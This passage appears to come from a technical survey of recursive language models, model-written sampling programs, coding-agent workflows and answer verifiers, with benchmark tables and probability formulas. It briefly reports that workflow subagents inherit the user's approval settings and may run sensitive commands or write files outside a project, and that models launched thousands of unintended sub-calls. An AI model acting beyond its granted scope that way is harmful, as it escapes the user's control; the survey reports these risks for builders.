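Zhang and colleagues name three design choices that distinguish their algorithm from a seemingly very similar system, an agent that can run code and has a sub-call tool. Their algorithm keeps the prompt in a variable, whereas the agent starts with the prompt in its context and has to summarise when the context fills up. The algorithm also stores the answer in a variable, so the answer can be longer than anything the model could write out itself. Finally, its code can start sub-calls, whereas the agent has to write each request as a separate action, so it can delegate a few jobs but not 3,000.

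### Where the gains come from

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the root, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software projects. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that require several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to list all pairs of users that meet some condition. At depth 0, the root has the Python session but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can make ordinary calls, and at greater depths a sub-call can be a recursive language model with its own session. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where the paper reports it.

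| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with a sub-call tool | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Agent that summarises | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
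| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

At depth 1, the recursive model beat GPT-5 alone on every benchmark, but input length explains two of these wins. The BrowseComp-Plus documents run to at least six million tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in, and some of the CodeQA projects were also too long. The OOLONG inputs do fit, but the gain there was 12 points on 50 tasks, which chance alone could produce. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 tasks, but a rise from 0.1 to 58.0 is far too large to be luck. If 200 users meet the condition, the answer contains 19,900 pairs, far too many to write out by hand. A program needs one label per entry and can then list the pairs with two nested loops.

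The most informative comparison is with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. With the text in a file, it beat the depth-1 recursive model on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA and came within four points of it on OOLONG, but it did very badly when the text was in its prompt. Most of the gain on these three benchmarks therefore probably comes from keeping the text out of the prompt, which any agent with a file system can do. The paper's abstract omits this result and reports a median gain of 13% over Claude Code, which ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1.

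Sub-calls seem to help most when each line needs a judgement. Without them, the OOLONG score fell to 36.0, below GPT-5 alone, because the root model had to classify lines by keyword. On OOLONG-Pairs, the recursive model reached 43.9 even without sub-calls, while OpenCode with a file got 4.8. OpenCode may have scored lower because it had to write out its answer instead of returning a variable, but the experiment doesn't isolate that.

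Greater depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs and made little difference elsewhere. It lowered the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and at greater depth its sub-calls made them too.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, found similarly mixed results. One level of sub-calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%. But recursion lowered accuracy on simple tasks, in one case from 100% to 70%, and a second level led to endless sub-calls. On a task of finding one phrase in a long text, the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each condition had a single run of 20 questions, so only the large effects are reliable.

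Zhang and colleagues also tried long reasoning problems, on a benchmark called LongCoT-mini. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% and the recursive version 50.6%. The change varied widely by subject, with chess rising from 36.6% to 93.0% and maths falling from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding advice on how to split up the problems brought the total to 65.6%, with maths at 32.0%. The advice instructs the root to draw up a graph of sub-problems, solve them layer by layer, and check each answer before using it, so a person had designed much of the control flow behind the best result.

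### DisCIPL: generating a sampling program

In a recursive language model, the root can look at results and change its plan. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, instead have the model write a complete program first. In their system, DisCIPL, a capable planner (GPT-4o) writes the program and a small follower (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters) generates the text. The program is in LLaMPPL, the library for sequential Monte Carlo, and a copy of the follower writes each particle. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

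One task asks for a sentence with "Glasgow" in a fixed position. The generated program lets the follower choose most of the words, but inserts "Glasgow" where it belongs and scores it with `observe`. If the sentence starts with "The year begins", "Glasgow" is very unlikely to come next, so resampling replaces that sentence with ones in which the name fits. The planner can also use ordinary code to calculate reminders for the follower, such as the remaining budget. It also writes a check for the finished text.

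Grand and colleagues tested the system on COLLIE, a benchmark of writing tasks with strict rules, and on a small set of puzzles such as writing a poem with a fixed structure or planning a trip. The table shows the share of valid answers with 32 copies of the follower.

| Method | COLLIE sentences | COLLIE paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower alone | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
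| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A very small model did much better than GPT-4o on the sentences because the program did the counting. But the sentences read badly, and another model rated their coherence at 5.7 out of 10 with sequential Monte Carlo, compared with 9.1 for GPT-4o's sentences, most of which broke the rules. The planner also had help from programs in its prompt that the researchers had written by hand for other types of task. On the puzzles, giving the planner the reference program for the task itself improved the results noticeably.

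GPT-4o with a generated check and several attempts would have been a useful baseline, especially since the planner's checks were nearly always right. The follower, a 1-billion-parameter model, reached only 0.11 on the sentences with the same procedure, so step-by-step steering is clearly necessary for a model of that size, though it may not be for a stronger one.

### Familiar calls in unfamiliar tasks

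In a follow-up from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues propose why generated programs might cope with tasks unlike those in training. An ordinary agent puts every action and result into its next prompt, so a longer task produces a prompt unlike any the model has seen. A program can keep each call similar to those seen in training. For example, a root model that has learned to classify 100 letters with a loop can use the same loop for 3,000, and each sub-call still receives one letter. Zhang and colleagues call such a run "locally in-distribution".

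To test this, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model on its own often scored higher than the recursive version on the short tasks, but less of its performance carried over to the long ones. The recursive version's scores on the long tasks rose almost in step with its scores on the short ones. On tasks that plain code could solve, the model also generalised well with a Python session and no sub-calls. Some skills carried over between subjects, for example from finding texts in a similar style to finding similar maths problems.

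Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained models on the same recursive calculations, showing them either the full working or only the current sub-problem. Given enough data, both kinds of model did equally well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the models shown the full working failed, while those shown only the current sub-problem stayed accurate.

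The paper attributes this to shortcuts. In the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The full working includes the 4 and the 6. If some inner result happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model can learn to copy it instead of calculating. A model that never receives the inner working can't learn this shortcut.

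The weak point of the November explanation is the word "familiar". Zhang and colleagues check whether the model solves the sub-task reliably, not whether the sub-call's prompt resembles the training data. The claim is then close to saying that a program works if its parts work. The finding that a root model can learn to produce such parts from short examples is still useful.

Training on short tasks helped little with harder problems, raising the average score of Qwen3.8-27B as a recursive model only from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the root on artificial tasks, a method they call surrogate harness training. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 received separate examples and a few earlier runs, and worked out a program that would solve such tasks. It then built new tasks that the same program would solve but that had different content. For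 three of the benchmarks, some sub-calls were fake and returned a prepared answer, so training took much less compute.

They trained the model on 8,015 root runs of this kind, plus 1,465 runs of sub-calls for one benchmark. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9%, and needed 6.5 turns per task, down from 18.4. It delegated in 97.4% of runs, up from 43.2%. The score on LooGLE, a test on very long documents, rose from 51.4 to 82.0, but the score on BrowseComp-Plus stayed at about 65.

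This doesn't show that the model can handle unforeseen tasks, because the artificial tasks were designed around these eight benchmarks. The 2.4 points gained from general training on short tasks are probably a fairer estimate for those. RLM-27B also learned partly by imitating programs that a stronger model suggested, so a builder with access to that stronger model might prefer it as the root.

The last experiment chained four tasks, with each solved task unlocking the next. RLM-27B solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it should finish about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴) if chaining doesn't make the tasks harder. It finished 55.2% when it worked through them in one history. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised the figure to 77.5%. A model evidently has to learn to delegate well, and an instruction in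 the prompt may not be enough.

### What recursion can compute

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies what recursion makes possible in principle. Its recursive model can write a call, which opens a fresh context for a sub-problem, or a return, which closes that context and passes only the answer back. It has no Python session. Contexts waiting for an answer sit on a stack outside the model's window, so the main limit is $S$, the length of the longest single context, rather than the total size of the stack.

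Their main theorem applies when $S$ is at least the length of the input:

$$\mathsf{TIME}\!\left(2^{O(S)}\right)\subseteq \mathsf{RM}\!\left(O(S)\right)$$

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S$. The right side is the set of problems that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length proportional to $S$, with no limit on how deeply it recurses or how much it writes. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one growing text would need a context as long as the computation.

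A simple computer that changes one symbol on a tape at each step shows why so little context is enough. The symbol at a given position after step $t$ depends only on a few nearby symbols after step $t-1$. The model can find each of those symbols in the same way, by asking a fresh copy of itself. Each context holds the input, a position and a step number instead of the whole tape. Even for a million steps, the step number takes only about 20 binary digits.

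The recursion can take a long time. If every question leads to three more, going back 20 steps takes 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) calls, unless the system stores and reuses answers. The recursion may also have to go exponentially deep.

Yang and colleagues also compare recursion with summarising. They prove that no method confined to one context can do more than summarising can, that a single level of recursion can do just as much, and that deeper recursion can do more. The last result holds only if exponential time can solve more problems than the corresponding amount of memory, as most complexity theorists believe.

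These theorems describe what a suitably constructed model could do, not what training will produce. They also don't carry over directly to recursive language models with a Python session, because the session already provides memory outside the context. In the November paper, Zhang and colleagues treat depth 1 as equally powerful for that reason or a similar one. The theory applies better to agents that pass only text to each other. It also shows that recursion alone doesn't help with a long input, because each call still has to fit the text it needs to read. Storing the prompt in a variable solves that problem.

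### Handing over the loop as well

Even a recursive language model leaves some control to the harness, which keeps the history and decides when to call the root again. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes this too. The harness treats the model's output as a program and runs it:

$$\text{self-call}(\text{prefix}) := \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\text{prefix}))$$

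The model completes a text, and the harness evaluates the result. For another turn, the program has to call the model again and supply the context it needs.

O'Connor makes this precise by describing an agent as a set of states with two functions. One maps each state to a prompt, and the other maps a state and the model's output to the next state. In an ordinary agent, the model cannot reach some next states, whatever it writes. For example, if the harness always appends to the history, no output can delete an old message. In a self-programmed state, the model can reach any state of a full copy of the machine by writing the right output. O'Connor proves that the rule above creates such a state, from which the model could set up any agent design that a computer can run.

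The program's text is also the model's context. If a program reads a file or sends an email and then passes its own text to the next turn, running the new text would read the file or send the email again. SPELL, O'Connor's dialect of Lisp, prevents this by letting only the last expression in a program act on the outside world.

No model had been trained on SPELL, but GPT-5.4 could learn it from the prompt. Using SPELL at high effort, it solved 40 of the 80 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, solved 43 but cost about twice as much. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 with SPELL used 7 million tokens to Codex's 51 million, mainly because it dropped old tool results from its context. It did much worse than Codex on AppWorld, a test of everyday computer use, scoring 42.1% to Codex's 63.2%.

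In the coding benchmarks, O'Connor found only two attempts by the models to delegate work to other agents, and both probably did harm. Yet GPT-5.4 could write programs that called other agents when the task required it. It succeeded in all eight trials of a sealed-bid auction between copies of itself, and in seven of eight games of twenty questions. Giving a model full control over the program therefore doesn't mean that it will write an interesting one, at least without training.

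### Generated programs in coding agents

Commercial coding agents have adopted a more limited version, in which the generated script runs inside a fixed product. Zhang and colleagues name Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples in their November paper. Anthropic says its scripts are meant to reduce several problems that arise when one agent works for a long time. The agent may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may also judge its own results too favourably, or forget a restriction after several rounds of summarising. A script can give each of the 50 items to a fresh agent and have another agent try to refute the first agent's findings.

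The translation of the Bun runtime used several scripts in sequence. According to Anthropic, the first worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which the new language requires the programmer to state. The second translated the files, with two agents reviewing each one, and a third process repaired the code until it compiled and the tests ran. This job suits a generated program unusually well because the work splits into files and the old test suite can check the result.

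Anthropic also advises against using scripts for everything, and says most coding tasks don't need five reviewers. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) is a guide to folding subagents back into the main loop, which fits the evidence that splitting up a task often doesn't help.

### Runaway calls and unread programs

A loop can start far more calls than anyone intended. When Zhang and colleagues first gave Qwen3-Coder the prompt they had written for GPT-5, the model started thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. They added a warning to put more text into each call. In the letters example, putting five letters in each call would reduce 3,000 calls to 600.

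Costs also vary a lot between runs of the same system. On OOLONG, the depth-1 recursive model cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85. At depth 2, it cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median run was cheaper than the median GPT-5 call, but a few runs that failed to find an answer and kept trying raised the average. A builder who estimates the monthly bill from ten typical runs may therefore get a figure that is far too low.

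Using a lot of tokens doesn't guarantee a result either. Kotrys (2026), in *I burned all my tokens researching how to save tokens*, gave Claude Code's research feature one broad question. The feature started 111 agents and collected 123 claims to verify. After about half an hour, the account reached its usage limit with 25 claims verified and no final report. A script that wrote up its findings after each batch would have left a partial report.

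Vonk reports that Anthropic changed the trigger word for these scripts from "workflow" to "ultracode" because people who used the ordinary word were launching many agents by accident. Claude Code now shows the plan and asks for confirmation the first time a workflow starts, and users can set a token budget.

The hosted version has firmer limits. 林 (2026) reports in *Claude動態工作流進入beta，AI分工費用怎麼算？* that one run can start at most 1,000 agents, with up to 64 working at a time. When a run reaches its budget, the system stops sending new requests but lets the current ones finish. If 64 agents each have a 50-cent request under way, the bill can exceed the budget by $32. Developers have to set the budget when they create a session and can't add one later.

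A budget limits the cost of a bad program, but not what the program does. The security company PromptArmor points out that the agents in a workflow act under the approval settings of the user's main session, so they may run sensitive commands and write files outside the project. The user can at least read a workflow script before it runs. This isn't possible with a recursive language model, because the root model writes each piece of code after seeing what the last one printed. The system's builder can only set limits in advance and read the log afterwards.

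Reading the code may not reveal the mistake anyway. On one COLLIE task, GPT-4o wrote programs for DisCIPL that compared the candidate sentences after every word. The required words were improbable, so the comparison eliminated the sentences that contained them, and adding copies of the follower beyond eight made the results worse. Yet the comparison looks sensible, and Grand and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to write it even when its prompt included a better program.

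The program for counting letters also has this kind of mistake. If a sub-call returns "Yes." with a full stop, the comparison with "yes" fails and the program doesn't count that letter. It would finish without an error and return a number that is too low. Since the root never reads the letters, nothing in its history would suggest that the number is wrong.

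## Checking answers and intermediate steps

A one-line check that stops the letter-counting program when a sub-call returns anything except "yes" or "no" would expose the program's mistake. It would not show whether the "yes" and "no" answers are right. Checks vary widely in how much they verify, and a cascade that retries until an output passes can return any wrong answer that its check misses.

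### From proof checkers to self-review

A proof checker is the strongest check a cascade can contain. It tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats a proof that passes as guaranteed to be correct. But the guarantee covers only the statement as written. If a cascade has to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

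Tests and simulators run the answer and compare the result with what should happen. A pass shows only that the answer works on the inputs tested. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests but failed a more thorough set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted every number to an integer first. The standard tests didn't reveal this error because they contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

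Automatic checks also reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a common GSM8K scoring script that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. A correct answer phrased differently gets no credit.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score answers. A high score means only that an answer resembles those labelled right in training, and the same score can mean different things for answers from different solvers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 19 trained verifiers on MATH-500. With 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver, so a builder who changes the solver should also reset the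 threshold.

A second model can judge output without any training, and it can check for anything that can be described in words. Its approval means only that it found no fault, which can be weak evidence that the output is correct. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models accepted 93% of the right answers to MATH-500 problems and 51% of the wrong ones.

The weakest check is to ask a model to review its own work. This may catch a slip that the model makes only occasionally, such as a dropped minus sign. If the model is wrong about a fact, its review will probably repeat the error. In 2022, Dohan and colleagues described preliminary evidence that models could critique their own reasoning, which is weak support for relying on self-review. A builder with no better check should at least give the review to a fresh call that doesn't receive the original reasoning.

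### How verifiers learn

Dohan and colleagues credit Cobbe and colleagues (2021) with training a separate model to filter solutions. One way to train this verifier is to sample many solutions to questions with known answers and label each solution by whether its final answer is correct. The result is called an outcome reward model. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't show whether the reasoning is sound. A solution to the apple problem that omits the loose apples but reaches 15 by luck is labeled "right", which teaches the verifier to accept bad reasoning.

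A process reward model learns from a label on every step of a solution. The standard reference is Lightman and colleagues (2023). Step labels show where a solution went wrong, but *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes producing them as complex and costly, and says this results in less robust verifiers.

Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three versions of a verifier. The first receives a problem and a solution, and answers yes or no. The second marks each step correct or incorrect before its final verdict. The third also writes a rationale before it marks each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes how to train the third kind to write critiques like those in a reference set and, at the same time, to give each step the right score.

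Verifiers that write out a rationale seem to need fewer labels. The verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), trained on as few as 8,000 step labels, outperformed both a model acting as judge without such training and verifiers that output only a score, even though the latter were trained on orders of magnitude more labels. But each candidate needs a full written critique, so checking an answer can take as much compute as producing it.

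A verifier can also use a model's internal activations instead of its text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to separate true claims from false ones. They tested pairs of models from a set of 15 open models on the same claims. With text verdicts, both models in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time. With probes, that fell to 9.1%. They then trained a detector to find the remaining shared errors among claims both models had accepted. It rated a false claim as more likely to be wrong than a true one about 82% of the time on familiar data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. Probes require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

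### What a pass is worth

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 70 of the 700 wrong answers. So 270 of the 340 accepted answers, or about 79%, are right.

On a harder task, the solver might be right only 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the same verifier would pass 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so a passed answer would be right about 8% of the time. The verifier's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more wrong answers for it to let through.

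The calculation is simplest with odds. If $p$ is the solver's success rate, $\tau$ is the share of right answers that pass and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f}$$

In both cases the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9. To reach 79% on the harder task, it would have to multiply them by about 380, so it could pass only about one wrong answer in 420.

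It is tempting to make up for a weak verifier by sampling until something passes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. Let $a=\tau p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and let $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$ be the chance that it passes at all. If the program makes $N$ attempts and returns a random one of those that pass, it returns a right answer with probability

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

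The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$, which is the 79% or 8% from above, doesn't depend on $N$, so more attempts don't improve it.

| Attempts | Solver right 30%: a right answer exists | The program returns one | Solver right 1%: a right answer exists | The program returns one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
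| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 8.3% |

In 100 attempts at the hard task, the solver usually finds a right answer, but the program almost always returns a wrong one.

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes passing answers less reliable as the program keeps trying. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 30% and half 1%. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 62% are right. If the program continues until every task has a passing answer, only 44% are right. Of the answers that first pass on the tenth attempt, about 21% are right, because most of the tasks still without a passing answer by then are hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks on which an answer passes once in $N$ attempts, showing that a pass is more likely to be false when $N$ is larger. A program should therefore record how many attempts each answer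 took and treat late passes as less reliable.

Trying longer still produces more right answers. In the mixed example, the share of tasks with a right answer rises from 14% to 44%, but the share with a wrong answer rises from 8% to 56%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, an answer that passes the check is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The 79% answer falls just short.

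### Selecting the best of several answers

Stroebl and colleagues tested this with real programs by drawing 200 solutions to each HumanEval task. They used the standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which of the passing solutions were correct. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, ignoring the cost of the attempts. They also found that some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were allowed, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

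Iyengar appears to find the opposite, that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, so both findings can be true. Suppose every correct program passes. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong, even though the tests catch a larger share of its mistakes.

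So the studies support the calculation for checks that only pass or reject. But many verifiers give each answer a score, and a program can return the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection, can beat the limit because an answer with a very high score may be more reliable than the average passed answer. Suppose a verifier gives its top score to 20% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With the solver that is right 30% of the time, a top-scored answer is right about 90% of the time, but the program needs about 15 attempts to get one, compared with three to get a pass.

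Picking the highest-scored answer depends on whether correct answers get the top scores. Iyengar tested Weaver, a 2025 system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% when model judges picked the answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Weaver reached only about 43%, while a single call to a judge reached 46% to 49%.

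A builder can test a scorer on samples that already exist. Rank $n$ answers to one question by score, with the highest first, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer in place $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the program draws $k$ of these answers at random, the one in place $j$ wins when it is drawn and the other $k-1$ all score lower. Adding up the chances of this for the right answers, as *V-STaR* (2024) does, gives the accuracy of best-of-$k$:

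$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1} c_j\,\frac{\binom{n-j}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose four answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are wrong, right, right and wrong. Best-of-1 and best-of-2 are both right 50% of the time, best-of-3 is right 25% of the time, and best-of-4 is never right, because the full set always includes the top-scoring wrong answer. If average accuracy over many questions starts to fall like this as the number of samples grows, the program should draw fewer.

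Rejecting answers can also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an agent fixed 32.5% of the issues with one attempt. Adding a verifier that judged the patches without running them lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected some that worked. The same verifier was useful when the agent made several attempts.

These choices depend so much on the solver, the verifier and the budget that fixed rules do badly. Iyengar fitted the formula to a small set of tasks with known answers, then used it to choose the number of attempts and checks for new tasks. The best version of this method came within 0.7 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The procedure should carry over to current models, but the exact numbers won't, because the data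 came from older public releases.

### Models that make the same mistake

If one check isn't enough, a second model could check the answers again. Two checkers might each pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If their mistakes were independent and we kept only the answers both passed, 1% of wrong answers would get through. For the solver that is right 1% of the time, 45% of the kept answers would then be right, up from 8% with one checker.

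Their mistakes are not independent. Gorbett and colleagues write the chance that two checkers both accept a wrong answer as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of wrong answers that each accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They measured a correlation of about 0.25 for text verdicts, which raises the 1% to 3.25%. If the checkers are equally correlated on right answers, the kept answers are right about 21% of the time. The second opinion helps, but less than half as much as it seemed to.

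Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale, with answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to err together. Still, when models agree on a wrong answer, the reason makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion.

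Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. As the formula shows, the rate depends on the probes' individual error rates as well as their correlation, so a less accurate checker can cancel the benefit of a more independent one. Although the usual advice is to take the second model from a different company, a builder who has to choose between independence and accuracy should usually prefer the more accurate checker.

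Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine frontier models acting as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, most wrong answers were not accepted by a majority of judges, and using nine calls raised the score by as much as 4.8 points.

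Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade against a rubric, and found that both tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. Some of these shared errors may have arisen because the human graders followed conventions that no judge had been told about.

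Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text verdicts, depending on the data. In the rest, at least one model accepted only the false claim, so its answers were consistent but wrong.

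### When checking is easier than solving

Checks are worth adding if recognising a right answer is easier than finding one, as it clearly is for some tasks. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 and 97 are factors takes one multiplication. In such cases, ordinary code can test the answer, and a model that isn't good at the calculation can leave it to a tool. *T1* (2025) proves that, for simple sums, a verifier with access to an exact addition check makes no errors and doesn't have to memorise anything from its training data.

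Checking fails when the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver, because a checker that lacks that knowledge can't pick out the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Part of that gap arose because the vote included weaker models.

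Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it shared some of their mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it couldn't answer itself. A weak model is therefore a poor judge of a strong one, unless it can run a test to check the answers.

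Claims that something is absent are also hard to check. A reviewer can confirm a security hole by exploiting it, but has to go through the whole program to confirm that it has none.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are particularly hard to check because nobody can run one to see whether the research would be worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

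Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

Some of the models' failures look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues showed the models the question that had prompted each proposal, and the models put too much weight on how well the proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't reliably help the other models.

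The researchers' judgements are also uncertain. Before the discussions, and without the confidence filter, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. TASTE therefore measures agreement with confident researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that people seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. Both might do better with more time.

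Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed AI research problem, another agent runs them, and the model uses the results to choose what to try next. On average across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert on each task with less than half of the computing power. The two benchmarks test different skills and mostly different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a cascade for research should put its budget into small trial experiments before adding more judges.

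## Keeping errors from building up over long chains

A check that lets through one wrong answer in a hundred may be good enough for a single question, but not for a long chain of steps that depend on each other. If each step is right with probability $p$ and the steps fail independently, all $s$ steps are right with probability $p^s$. At 99% per step, a 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising the rate to 99.9% per step brings the 1,000-step chain back to 37%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

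### When the arithmetic misleads

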